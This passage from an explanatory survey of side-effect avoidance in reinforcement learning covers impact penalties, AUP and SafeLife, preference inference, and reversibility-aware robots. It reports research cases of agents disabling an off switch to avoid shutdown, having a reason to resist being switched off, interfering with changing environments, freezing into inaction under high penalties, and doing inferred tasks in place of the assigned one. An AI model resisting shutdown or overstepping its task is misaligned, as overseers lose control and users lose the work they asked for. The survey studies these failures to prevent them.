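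Closing the door undoes the robot's own action, just as putting the vase back on the belt did. But rescuing the vase was the purpose of the task, while opening the door was only a means. The stepwise baseline removes the incentive to undo either action. The researchers therefore returned to the inaction baseline, under which the vase at home is intact, so the robot has a reason to close the door.

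They also replaced the penalty with a reward. Side effects matter, they argue, because people may want the agent to do something else afterwards in the same place. A robot that has broken the vase can't later put flowers in it. The method imagines a future task for every possible state, each consisting of reaching that state, and adds

β × D × Σ F(i) × γⁿ

to the agent's reward. F(i) is the probability of future task i, which the researchers set equal for all tasks, and n is the number of steps that the agent would need to complete it. D is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that.

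On its own, this reward brings interference back. Some future tasks involve the sushi, so the agent should take it before the customer eats it. To prevent this, the method imagines a second agent that starts from the baseline state, and gives the reward only once both agents have reached the goal. In a world without chance, γⁿ then becomes

γ^max(n, n′)

where n′ is the number of steps from the baseline. If the customer has eaten the sushi in the baseline, n′ is infinite for any task that involves the dish. The reward for such a task is 0 whatever the agent does, and it has nothing to gain by taking the food.

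Suppose another goal is 3 steps from the baseline and 5 from the agent's present state, with γ = 0.9. The agent gets 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 for it instead of 0.9³ ≈ 0.73. The loss of 0.14 equals the penalty for that state under truncated relative reachability, before averaging. The two methods create the same incentives when nothing is random. The researchers prove that, under the same condition, an agent without a task can never do better than follow the baseline.

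The proof doesn't cover chance events. Suppose a person walks into the room one time in ten and knocks over a vase. The agent should leave the person alone when that happens and avoid breaking the vase itself the other nine times. To do this, it would have to know whether the person would have knocked over the vase in its absence, and the researchers don't see how to give it that knowledge outside a simulation.

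The table shows the average number of interferences per episode for the sushi world and the average number of side effects per episode for the others. The vase here stands on the shortest path rather than on a belt. In the coin worlds, the agent collects two or three coins with boxes in the way.

| Added reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
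| Being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not run |
| Future tasks with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not run |
| Future tasks with baseline, neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

Rewarding the agent for being able to return to the start helped only where the task needed no irreversible action. In the coin worlds, a coin disappears when the agent collects it, so collecting one lost the agent that reward whatever it did with the boxes. The exact future-task method ran out of memory with three coins. An agent that used a neural network to estimate the values could handle that world, but it still caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent without the extra reward.

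Krakovna and colleagues chose β more fairly this time, because a designer could make the same choice without seeing a hidden score. They took the highest value that still let the agent complete its task. For the neural network, they accepted 90 percent of the full task reward as completion.

Returning to the inaction baseline also brings back offsetting, in which the agent rescues the vase and then puts it back on the belt. The 2020 solution is to change the task reward so that the agent earns it in every state where the vase is intact, not once for the rescue. The agent would then lose more reward by putting the vase back than it would avoid in penalties. Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. A reward high enough to prevent offsetting may also be high enough to make the agent ignore other damage in those states. Some tasks have no state that counts as finished. An agent that keeps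 earning reward after the task is complete also has a reason to resist being switched off. They conclude that nobody has yet found a baseline that permits closing the door and rules out returning the vase.

### Reading preferences from the room

All these methods penalize the agent for removing an option, even one that nobody wanted. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, propose that the agent infer which changes matter from the state of the room when it arrives, because the people living there have already arranged it to suit themselves. If a fragile vase in the middle of the floor is still intact, its owner, Alice, has presumably been walking around it to avoid breaking it.

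The method assumes that Alice usually chooses actions that serve her preferences, and asks how likely each candidate reward function makes the present room:

P(room | Alice's reward) = Σ P(past | Alice's reward)

The sum runs over every sequence of past states and actions that ends with the room as it is now. The method picks the most plausible reward function and adds it to the one the designer wrote, using a weight to balance the two.

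Suppose Alice has crossed the room ten times and the vase is still intact. If she didn't care about the vase, she would have had a 30 percent chance of breaking it on each crossing, so its chance of surviving all ten would have been 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 percent. If she did care, it would certainly have survived. A robot that at first considered both equally likely should now be about 97 percent sure that she cares.

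Shah and colleagues compared their method with relative reachability and with a simple penalty on any change to the room's listed features.

| Room | Penalty on changes | Relative reachability | Inferred preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase near the robot's path | Avoids the vase | Avoids the vase | Avoids the vase |
| Toy train running on a track | Breaks the train | Leaves the train alone | Leaves the train alone |
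| Apple trees and a basket, no stated task | Does nothing | Does nothing | Picks apples |
| Train that needs a new battery, which the stated task omits | Lets the train stop | Lets the train stop | Replaces the battery |
| Vase far from Alice's usual path | Avoids the vase | Avoids the vase | Breaks the vase |

The penalty on changes made the robot break the train, because a broken train stays where it is. The relative reachability penalty prevented this but counted using up a battery as damage. The third robot inferred Alice's preferences from the state of the room. Since one battery was gone and the train was running, it concluded that she wanted the train to run.

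The robot broke the distant vase because Alice's path never went near it. The vase would have survived whether or not she cared about it, so its survival was no evidence that she did. When the robot was unsure where Alice had started, it also considered paths on which she might have hit the vase, so it avoided the vase.

The robot must also assume how long Alice has been active. It learns little if the assumed time is too short. If the assumed time is too long, the robot still learns what to avoid, since a vase that has survived longer is stronger evidence that Alice avoids breaking it. But it gets worse at inferring tasks, because two apples picked in 100 steps suggest that Alice hardly wants apples.

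Krakovna and colleagues expected this method to cause interference in changing environments because it uses the starting state as a baseline. The toy train example is some evidence against this, since the robot learned to give no weight to the train's position. But the train keeps running as long as the robot stays out of its way, whereas the sushi disappears for good if the robot leaves it alone, so the objection may still hold for the sushi belt.

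Shah and colleagues gave their robot the rules of its world and a hand-made list of features, including the number of broken vases. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021), Lindner, Shah and colleagues replaced both with learned models. Their agent could reproduce a particular skill of a simulated robot after seeing a single state from a skilled performance. The inference can therefore work beyond small grids, though this experiment tested copying a skill rather than avoiding damage.

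Picking apples unasked is a mixed success, because a robot that infers tasks may do them instead of the one Alice gave it. The method also can't detect preferences that the world satisfies without anyone's effort. People want the air to contain oxygen, but nobody had to put it there, so a robot that looked only for signs of human effort would not learn to protect it.

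## SafeLife: side effects in a large changing world

The worlds with the box and the sushi belt had a few dozen states, and each contained a single side effect to avoid. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a harder test, a computer game full of fragile patterns that can keep changing long after the agent touches them.

SafeLife extends the Game of Life, the mathematician John Conway's rules for a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. Each cell has eight neighbours, and at every step:

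- A dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes to life.
- A living cell with fewer than two or more than three living neighbours dies.
- Every other cell stays as it is.

A square of four living cells is stable, because each has three living neighbours. If someone removes one of the four, the gap has three living neighbours and fills at the next step. But if someone adds a fifth cell beside the square, two of the original cells have four living neighbours and die. After four steps, no living cells are left. Other disturbances spread across the grid.

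The agent walks around this grid and can add or remove living cells next to it. It earns 3 points for each living cell it creates in a marked area or 1 point for each red cell it removes, and then heads for an exit. Green patterns earn nothing, so the reward gives the agent no reason to avoid damaging them. Some levels also contain spawners, which produce yellow cells at random. Cells beside the agent freeze, so it can disrupt a moving pattern just by walking past. A program generates the levels, which stops the agent from memorising a safe route.

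### Comparing two futures

Wainwright and Eckersley measure side effects against an inaction baseline. A single state would be a poor baseline because the world keeps changing, so they sample 1,000 successive states after the episode ends, once with the agent's changes and once as if it had never acted. For each square, they calculate how often a green cell is alive there.

The deviation measure is the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one of these maps into the other. Moving a cell by k squares contributes tanh(k/5) to the distance, which is about 0.20 for one square and 0.76 for five. Adding or removing a cell contributes 1. If the agent delays a flashing row of three cells by one step, the averages don't change, so the distance is 0. If the agent destroys the row, the distance is 3.

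Wainwright and Eckersley use this measure only for testing, because an agent trained on it would learn only to protect green cells. They trained agents with PPO, one of the standard algorithms from Safety Gym, and in some runs subtracted a penalty from the reward for each cell that differed from its starting state. The table shows some of their averages over 100 levels, with damage given as a share of the maximum possible.

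| Task | Penalty per cell | Task completed | Steps | Green damage | Yellow damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, still level | 0 | 48% | 499 | 0.35 | None present |
| Create patterns, still level | 2 | 27% | 978 | 0.13 | None present |
| Remove red cells, still level | 0 | 76% | 69 | 0.27 | None present |
| Remove red cells, still level | 2 | 53% | 562 | 0.10 | None present |
| Remove red cells, spawners | 0 | 76% | 131 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
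| Remove red cells, spawners | 0.5 | 70% | 988 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| Remove red cells, spawners | 1.5 | 1% | 1,001 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

Without a penalty, side effects fell by 30 to 50 percent early in training, but after that agents did not become safer as they grew more skilful. In still levels, the penalty reduced the damage but made the agent considerably worse at the task. In levels with spawners, it made the agent destroy yellow cells as they appeared, because each new cell changed the level from its starting state. This is the same interference as in the sushi belt example, on a larger scale. In a third task, where the agent only had to reach the exit, a penalty of 0.1 cut the success rate from 64 to 6.7 percent without reducing the damage.

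### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Relative reachability would avoid some of these faults, but it compares every pair of states, which is hopeless in a world this size. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed attainable utility preservation (AUP), which looks at goals instead of states. The designer supplies some auxiliary reward functions in addition to the task reward. The agent doesn't pursue them, but it learns how well it could, and pays a penalty for changing that:

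AUP reward = R(s, a) − λ × (1/n) × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op)|

Here R is the task reward, n is the number of auxiliary rewards, and Qᵢ(s, a) is the most auxiliary reward i the agent could expect to collect after taking action a in state s. The weight λ has the same role as β in relative reachability.

Suppose an agent can walk through a green pattern or around it, and has two auxiliary rewards with these invented values:

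| Action | First auxiliary value | Second auxiliary value | Average change from no-op |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-op | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Walk around | 9.8 | 6.1 | (0.2 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.15 |
| Walk through | 7 | 8 | (3 + 2) / 2 = 2.5 |

In this example, the task reward is 1 for walking through, 0.9 for walking around and 0 for standing still. With λ = 0.1, the agent gets 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 for walking through and 0.9 − 0.015 = 0.885 for walking around, so it takes the detour. It would do the same for any λ between about 0.043 and 6.

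Walking through the pattern raises the second value, and this gain still adds to the penalty, as it does in the absolute version of relative reachability. In five small test worlds, AUP with a model of the future passed every test, including one with an off switch. A version that counted only losses disabled the switch.

### Why random goals can protect a box

The auxiliary rewards in those tests were random numbers, one for each state, unrelated to crates, vases or people. They worked because very different goals often depend on the same options. In the 2019 paper's example, someone who goes hiking can't reach the airport as quickly.

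The ten-state box world from the last section shows the effect in numbers. Pushing the box into the corner leaves four states within reach, and pushing it to the right leaves eight. Give each state a random reward between 0 and 1, and suppose that the agent can quickly reach the best available state and stay there. The best of m random numbers averages m/(m + 1), so the agent can expect per step:

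- Before any push: 10/11 ≈ 0.91
- After a push to the right: 8/9 ≈ 0.89
- After a push into the corner: 4/5 = 0.80

Pushing the box into the corner reduces the reward for a random goal by about 0.11 per step, more than five times the reduction from pushing it to the right, although no goal refers to the box. A random goal has a 60 percent chance of losing its best state in the corner push. With five goals, the chance that at least one loses its best state is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99 percent. Five random rewards were enough in the 2019 test with a crate.

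### One learned reward for billions of states

SafeLife has billions of states, and learning the value of a random reward over all of them would take far too much experience. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, replaced the random numbers with a single auxiliary reward learned from observations. Training had three stages:

1. The agent acts at random for 100,000 steps. An autoencoder, a neural network that compresses pictures and reconstructs them, learns to reduce each picture of the game to one number. That number is the auxiliary reward.
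2. Over the next million steps, the agent learns how much of this reward it could collect from each situation.
3. Over the last 3.9 million steps, it learns the task with the AUP penalty, while λ rises from 0.001 to 0.1.

The experiments compared AUP with four other agents. Two of these, PPO and DQN, are standard algorithms and had no penalty. The third was penalized for every cell that differed from its starting state. The fourth used AUP with a random weighted sum of the picture's pixels in place of the learned number. The table compares AUP and the starting-state penalty with PPO or with each other.

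| Task | AUP's side effects, as a share of PPO's | AUP's reward | Starting-state penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, few green cells | 27.8% | Higher than PPO's | Few side effects, less reward than AUP |
| Create patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower than PPO's | Fewer side effects and less reward than AUP |
| Create patterns, spawners | 39% | 111% of PPO's | Usually no reward at all |
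| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same as PPO's | Far fewer side effects, less reward than AUP |

AUP was worst at preventing damage when the task was to remove red cells, where it eliminated only a quarter of PPO's side effects. Its reward was worst in the levels with more green cells, where it earned less than both PPO and DQN. AUP's episodes in those levels lasted about 780 steps, compared with 472 for PPO.

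The starting-state penalty looks good in three of the four tasks because nothing in those levels changes by itself. In a still level, the number of changed cells is almost the same thing as the hidden measure of damage. The levels with spawners are the better test, and there AUP clearly won. DQN did extremely poorly in them. The random weighted sum added little in the other tasks but removed 48 percent of PPO's side effects here, with as much reward as AUP. (One sentence in the paper says that it did extremely poorly too, but the detailed results and the discussion contradict this.)

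The best figure, 27.8 percent, calls for caution because the researchers tuned their settings on that task alone and tested every agent on the same eight levels it had trained on. In separate runs on the same task, AUP's default settings earned 98 percent of PPO's reward with just over half of its side effects. Side effects tended to rise with the number of training levels, though even AUP's worst settings caused less damage than PPO.

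The higher reward surprised people who expected safety to reduce performance. Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty may act as a shaping reward that happens to speed up learning. They can't explain why one auxiliary reward worked better than four or eight, even though adding more had helped in the small worlds. They also acknowledge that changes far from the agent may not affect its auxiliary values. The penalty protects a distant pattern only if losing it would change what the agent could achieve.

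### Harm in small steps

AUP uses the stepwise inaction baseline, which ignores everything the agent did before its last action, as Lindner and colleagues point out. This might seem to let an agent do great harm through many steps that each look harmless.

In a world where nothing moves unless the agent moves it, splitting harm into small steps doesn't reduce the total penalty, apart from the discount on later penalties. Suppose an auxiliary reward depends only on the state, and V(s) is the most of that reward the agent could collect from state s. The penalty for a step from s to s′ is then λ × γ × |V(s′) − V(s)|. Before discounting, lowering V by 3 therefore incurs the same total penalty whether the agent does it at once or in thirty steps of 0.1. The agent can still do the harm if the reward for each small step is large enough to offset its penalty, but the same is true of one large step.

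The objection has more force when an action's effect comes later. *Conservative Agency* describes an agent that will be switched off unless it disables the switch within two steps. Its only auxiliary reward is 1 for each step that it stays on. With γ = 0.996, disabling the switch at the first step gives an auxiliary value of 250. Doing nothing gives 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the second step. The difference is only 1, although the action determines whether the agent stays on indefinitely. At the second step the penalty would be roughly 250, so the agent incurs a much smaller penalty by acting early.

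The remedy, as for the delayed effects in the last section, is to simulate the future. If the agent does nothing throughout, it is shut down, so the simulation shows what disabling the switch would change. AUP left the switch alone when it used this simulation, while the version without a model disabled it. The SafeLife experiments didn't simulate the future, so they don't have this protection.

### When doing nothing is unsafe or impossible

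The simulation assumes that the agent does nothing after its first action. Lindner and colleagues object that an agent considering a jump therefore can't take its landing into account. They suggest simulating the agent's current policy instead, but that requires predicting what the agent will do while it is still learning what to do.

Doing nothing can also be harmful, as the car on the winding road showed. Wainwright and Eckersley warn that such an agent might take its hands off the wheel as the least disruptive action. Some environments lack a no-op, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge, so a designer has to choose another default action, such as braking gently.

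### Finding a weight that works

The weight λ is as hard to choose as β was for relative reachability. In SafeLife, the AUP agent was more cautious with a final weight of 0.5 than with 0.1, and at higher weights it stopped moving.

*Conservative Agency* makes the penalty weight λ easier to choose by dividing the total change in auxiliary values by their total after a no-op. In its test worlds, the episode ends when the agent reaches the goal, which reduces all auxiliary values to 0. The ratio is then 1, so a goal with reward 1 is worth 1 − λ after the penalty, and no agent with λ above 1 will reach the goal. The paper suggests starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent does something useful.

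Lindner and colleagues reply that this can jump straight from inaction to harm. Suppose that even the detour around the green pattern changes the auxiliary values by 2.3 on average, as it might in a chaotic world, while walking through still changes them by 2.5. Then:

- Walk through: 1 − 2.5λ
- Walk around: 0.9 − 2.3λ
- Do nothing: 0

Above λ = 0.4 the agent stands still, and below 0.4 it walks through the pattern. No weight makes it take the detour.

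The May 2026 paper *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* adjusts the weight while the agent operates. After each action, someone or something reports a loss ℓ between 0 and 1, where 0 means no harm. The weight then becomes

λ + η × (ℓ − α)

where α is the average loss that the designer will accept and η is the size of the adjustment. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, an action with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.095, and each harmless action lowers it by 0.005. It takes 19 harmless actions to cancel one harmful one. The rule resembles the Lagrangian method in Safety Gym, but it changes the agent's choices in operation and not its training.

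The paper proves that after T actions the average loss is at most

α + ((λ* − λ₀)/η + 1) / T

where λ₀ is the initial weight, which must not exceed λ* + η, and λ* is a weight high enough to make the agent choose its default action everywhere. If λ₀ is 0 and λ* is 2, the limit is 0.26 after 100 actions, 0.071 after 1,000 and about 0.052 after 10,000. This holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an adversary has chosen. But it requires that the default action never causes a loss, that every other action has some penalty, and that the agent learns the true loss after each action. (With limited delay or noise in the reports, the paper proves weaker versions.)

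The guarantee also applies to an average, and the paper says the method is less suited to very rare catastrophes. In the chaotic example, the method could satisfy α = 0.05 by letting the agent destroy a pattern in one action out of 20. It combines inaction with a tolerable amount of harm because the penalty gives it no better option.

### A second agent that only cares about safety

Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright (2020), in *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)*, took the penalty out of the reward altogether. They train a safe agent whose only reward is for avoiding side effects, and a task agent that earns the task reward. During training the task agent also pays for differing from the safe agent:

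training loss = ordinary loss + β × distance between the two agents' action probabilities

One of the distance measures, the Jensen-Shannon distance, is 0 when the agents agree and at most about 0.69. For example, if the task agent has a 90 percent chance of stepping into a pattern and a 10 percent chance of waiting, and the safe agent has the reverse, the distance is about 0.37.

The safe agent has no information about the task, so designers can train it once and reuse it. Miret and colleagues trained a safe agent in still levels where the task was to remove cells, then used it without further training to guide an agent that creates patterns in changing levels. They also did the reverse. When the task was to remove cells in changing levels, an agent with an ordinary penalty caused little damage but hardly did the task, while every SARL agent learned it. The methods' results were closer in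 the other three tasks, and the agent with the ordinary penalty caused slightly less damage in one.

SARL depends more on the designer than AUP does, because its safe agent learns from a measure of side effects that SafeLife supplies, and in a kitchen somebody would have to provide that measure. Similar action probabilities also don't guarantee similar results, because small differences can add up, as the glucose task in *Correlated Proxies* showed. The comparison is generous to the agents, because the researchers kept the version of each one that did best on the test levels.

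### From the game to a robot

Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports AUP's results in small grid worlds and in worlds based on the Game of Life. Turner and colleagues had suggested that such a method could help in robotics, but no test of AUP on a physical robot from 2025 or 2026 has turned up, though one may exist. The 2026 paper on calibrating the weight doesn't include a robot test. The two TurtleBots in Rustagi and Saisubramanian's experiment used a side-effect penalty, but it came from a model of the particular harm rather than a general measure of impact.

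The SafeLife training procedure would be hard to use on a physical robot. It begins with 100,000 random actions, and the penalty has no effect until step 1.1 million, so the robot could do a lot of damage before then. Turner and colleagues say their agent can make serious mistakes during training even after the penalty starts. SARL also works only with a fixed set of discrete actions, whereas a robot's motors need continuous commands. A designer could train in a simulator instead, but the penalty would then protect only what the simulator contains.

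## Robots that learn to undo their actions

Roboticists have a practical reason, as well as a safety reason, to keep a learning robot out of states it can't leave. SafeLife can generate a new level when an agent ruins one, but a physical robot that drops its tool behind a bench learns nothing more until a person fetches the tool.

### Dead ends in planning

A dead end is a state from which no sequence of actions leads to the goal. If a robot has to bring a box to the middle of a room and instead pushes it into a corner, it has reached a dead end, because it can't pull the box out.

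An action the agent can undo never creates a dead end, because if the agent could reach the goal before the action, it can undo the action and follow its original plan. Some irreversible actions don't create dead ends either. The disk agent can't restore paper.tex, which has no copy, but deleting the file meets the goal of bringing disk use below 90 percent, so a planner that avoids only dead ends would still delete it.

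*On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, 2020) studies how a planner can tell whether it can undo an action. The paper calls an action uniformly reversible if the same plan undoes it regardless of the state in which the agent took it. For the disk agent, compressing a file is uniformly reversible, because uncompressing it always restores the earlier state.

Deleting paper.tex is more complicated. If the tape holds a copy, the agent can restore the file from there. If a colleague's computer holds one, the agent can fetch it over the network. If at least one of these places always has a copy, the agent can undo every deletion, but no single plan works in all cases. If neither place has a copy, the deletion is irreversible.

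Checking whether an action can be reversed can take a lot of computation. A model with 30 facts can have more than a billion states, and a reverse plan may have to pass through many of them. Morak and colleagues show that, with no limit on the length of the reverse plan, the check is PSPACE-hard, like planning itself. It is therefore at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. With a limit on length, the check is harder than planning under the same kind of limit, because it may have to cover every state in which the agent could take the action, while an ordinary planner needs only one plan from one initial state.

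The researchers therefore propose incomplete algorithms, which find reverse plans for some of the relevant states. *Weak and Strong Reversibility of Non-deterministic Actions*, by Med, Chrpa and colleagues, extends the theory to actions with several possible results. Morak, Chrpa and colleagues (2026) extend it to general action templates, such as "delete file f" for any f, and find that no algorithm can answer some of the resulting questions in every case.

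### Exploring only where a return is likely

A robot in unfamiliar terrain doesn't have a complete model it can use to check whether an action can be undone. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, let such a robot explore only while it can probably return to its starting point. They compare this to a skier who avoids slopes that end in a valley without a lift.

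The designer chooses a home state and a safety level δ. An exploration policy is acceptable if there is a return policy for which

P(the robot gets home after a recall at a random time) ≥ δ

With δ = 0.98, a robot helicopter learning to fly should have a 98 percent chance of landing safely when the experiment ends.

The robot has to calculate this probability from uncertain beliefs about the terrain, and averaging those beliefs gives the wrong answer. Suppose the only way out of a crater is a slope that the robot can either always climb or never climb, with equal probability. Its true chance of getting out is 50 percent. In the averaged model, each attempt succeeds half the time, so the robot has only about a 0.1 percent chance of failing ten times in a row, and the crater looks safe.

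Moldovan and Abbeel correct for this by subtracting 2p(1 − p) for each attempt at a move, where p is the probability that the move is possible. If p is 0.8, the correction is 0.32 per attempt. The expected number of attempts in the averaged model is 1.25, so the total correction is 0.4, and the robot treats a return that is 80 percent likely as 60 percent likely. The correction makes the method more cautious than necessary, but it guarantees the safety level if the beliefs are right. It also makes the problem manageable. Deciding exactly whether an acceptable policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

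They tested the method on a simulated Mars rover, using real terrain data for an area of 2 by 1 kilometres. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater that it couldn't leave. The table shows how much the rover's uncertainty about the terrain fell in 15,000 steps.

| Safety level δ | Reduction in uncertainty | Planning time per step |
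|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |
| No constraint | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |

The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater, so it learned less than half as much as a rover with even the most cautious setting. A constraint of 0.98 based on the averaged model did as badly as no constraint. The rover did best at a safety level δ that allowed a 30 percent chance of losing it, which few owners would accept. At δ = 1, safe exploration was impossible.

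Researchers still use Martian terrain for such tests. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) judges safety by the slope of the ground. On a 40-by-40 grid, its method certified nearly three times as many safe states as an earlier method and finished exploring in 0.79 seconds instead of 10.73.

### One policy for the task and one for the way back

Moldovan and Abbeel's rover plans on a grid of squares, which would be impractical for a robot arm with many joints. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, have the robot learn to return instead. One policy does the task, and a second, the reset policy, earns reward for bringing the robot and its surroundings back to the initial state. Before the robot takes an action a in state s, it checks whether

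Q_reset(s, a) > Q_min

where Q_reset is the total reward that the reset policy can expect after the action and Q_min is a threshold. If a successful reset earns 1 and anything else earns 0, Q_reset is the probability of getting back.

In one of the paper's tasks, a simulated arm pushes a puck to a goal and can knock it out of reach. Values there range from 0 to 100, and the usual threshold is 10. Twenty neural networks estimate each value, and the robot uses the lowest estimate. With invented estimates, an episode could go like this:

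1. The task policy proposes a push towards the goal. The estimates range from 55 to 70, so the robot makes the push.
2. The puck is now near the edge of the workspace, and the task policy proposes another push. The estimates range from 6 to 40. Because 6 is below the threshold, the robot doesn't make this push, and the reset policy takes over.
3. The reset policy pushes the puck back towards its starting point. If the reset reward exceeds 0.7 out of a possible 1, the reset has succeeded and the task policy starts again.
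4. If the reset fails, the two policies continue taking turns from wherever the puck is. After N failed resets in a row, the robot asks for a manual reset.

The usual method resets the environment after every episode. The table gives the results for four of the five simulated tasks. Results for the fifth, a walking robot on a 6-metre cliff, appear only in the paper's graphs.

| Task | What the robot can't undo | Result |
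|---|---|---|
| Catch a ball in a cup | Nothing | Learned without any manual resets |
| Insert a peg in a hole | Nothing | Learned, and needed no more manual resets after about a million steps |
| Push a puck to a goal | Knocking the puck out of reach | Same final reward as the usual method, with half the manual resets |
| Run along a 14-metre cliff ("cheetah") | Jumping off | Higher final reward than the usual method, with about a tenth of the manual resets |

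The reset policy also helped in tasks where no mistake was irreversible. Without it, a robot that had caught the ball kept it in the cup to collect the reward, so it never practised catching the ball from below. In the peg task, the researchers swapped the policies' roles, so the reset policy inserted the peg and the other policy pulled it out. At first the robot aborted as soon as the peg was slightly out of the hole, because it couldn't yet reinsert the peg from further away. As it improved, it practised from greater distances. A robot that practised only insertion never learned the task.

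The designer can reduce manual resets further by raising the threshold or allowing more reset attempts. In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 reduced manual resets by 78 percent without slowing the agent down. In another comparison on the puck task, allowing one reset attempt reduced manual resets by 64 percent, and allowing four reduced them by about 86 percent. But four attempts also reduced the robot's reward, by less than 25 percent, because it spent longer trying to recover pucks that were out of reach. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) addresses this problem by training a classifier to detect whether the current state is irreversible.

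Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that a robot can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has been in that state, or a similar one, and needed a manual reset. Their method also treats all manual resets as equally bad, although a broken wine glass is worse than a block that has slid off the table. They suggest penalizing some resets more than others, but didn't test this. They also didn't test the method on a physical robot, which would have to work out from noisy sensors whether it was back at the start.

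### Guessing which event came first

An agent can also learn about reversibility without a home state or a reset reward. Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, train a neural network to put pairs of observations in chronological order. If A always comes before B, the agent probably can't get from B back to A. They estimate

precedence(A, B) = P(A comes before B, given that both occur)

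Ferret (2021), in *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates this with a glass and a rubber ball. A glass that falls off a table is always whole before it is broken, so the precedence is 1. A ball bounces back up, so it is at table height before it is on the floor about as often as after, and the precedence is 0.5. The agent treats an action as irreversible when its precedence exceeds a chosen threshold.

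The agent can use this estimate either to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each irreversible action, or to reject such actions and choose again until it finds a reversible one.

Ferret reports three tests. In the first, walking on grass turned it brown. An ordinary agent took a short cut across the grass, while an agent with the penalty kept to the path. In the second, the agent had to balance a pole on a cart for up to 50,000 steps. Standard agents typically scored below 3,000, but an agent that chose actions at random and filtered them reached the maximum with a suitable threshold.

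The third test was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them. With the penalty, the agent got stuck less often and solved virtually all the levels. About half of Sokoban levels require at least one irreversible push, for example because a target is next to a wall. The penalty still allows such pushes, so the agent can solve levels that a perfect filter would make impossible.

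Temporal order can make reversible actions look irreversible, and vice versa. If a robot opens drawers and never closes them, each drawer in its data is closed before it is open, so opening a drawer looks irreversible even though the robot could easily close it. The result depends on what the robot happened to do as well as what it can do. If the recording continues while a person sweeps up a broken glass and puts out a new one, the data contain a whole glass after a broken one, so breaking a glass looks reversible.

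The method also compares only observations that fall within a fixed time window. In one of Ferret's Sokoban examples, undoing a push takes 17 actions. With a ten-step window, the agent would never see the push undone and would treat it as irreversible. *Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises this fixed window and the use of a single threshold for every situation. It replaces the network with a running estimate whose horizon the designer can change without retraining, and adds an explicit way to roll back mistakes.

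### When the task requires an irreversible step

A robot that avoids every irreversible action can't crack eggs for an omelette. *Leave no Trace* assumes that the robot can return from at least one of the states where the task reward is highest, so it isn't suited to tasks that always end irreversibly.

In *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) allow irreversible actions but require more evidence before them. Their simulated rover maintains equipment at a base near the Moon's south pole. In one mission, a power unit has failed and the spare module is unusable. The only working modules are in units that are still running, and removing one permanently damages its connector. The rover needs permission from Earth to remove one. Getting permission takes about five minutes, and Earth will soon set below the horizon.

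A foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model, proposes the rover's actions, and a separate program decides whether to allow them. The program marks each fact as true, false or unknown, using only trusted initial information and measurements. It allows a reversible action unless one of its preconditions is known to be false. It allows an irreversible action only when every precondition is known to be true. If any are unknown, it looks for the measurements that would settle them using the fewest resources. The program treats permission from Earth as a precondition too.

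The researchers compared this rule with two existing ones in 165 full runs, 44 of them with conventional space software, and in 254,000 simpler simulated trials. They counted an action as hazardous if it was irreversible and one of its preconditions was false. The last column gives the share of trials with a hazardous action when all measurements were correct, across different rates of planner error.

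| Rule | Before a reversible action | Before an irreversible action | Trials with a hazardous action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues' rule | Nothing known to be false | Everything known to be true | 0% |
| FF-Replan | Nothing known to be false | Nothing known to be false | 7.4–8.3% |
| K-replanner | Everything known to be true | Everything known to be true | 0% |

The rover took no hazardous actions in 58 full runs under the new rule and 8 in 36 full runs under FF-Replan. Six of those 8 actions were attempts to deliver cargo to an occupied stand. Each attempt left the cargo on the ground, where the rover couldn't pick it up.

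The extra sensing usually took little time. Under the new rule, 17 of the 19 sets of measurements before irreversible actions took 5.7 seconds, the time needed to read a serial plate, and the other two took more than 150 seconds. But the rover may also have to prepare for a measurement. In one delivery, it needed an empty gripper to read the plate but had already picked up the cargo. Putting the cargo down, reading the plate and picking the cargo up again took about eight minutes. On the nine missions with unusual faults, obstacles or wrong records, the median time was 991 seconds under the new rule and 801 seconds under FF-Replan. These figures exclude the foundation model's response time.

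Checking everything was even slower. On those missions, the median run took 1.50 times as long as the fastest run under K-replanner and 1.10 times as long under the new rule. K-replanner could also leave the rover stuck, because the rover needed an empty gripper to inspect a support but couldn't put its cargo down on a support it hadn't inspected.

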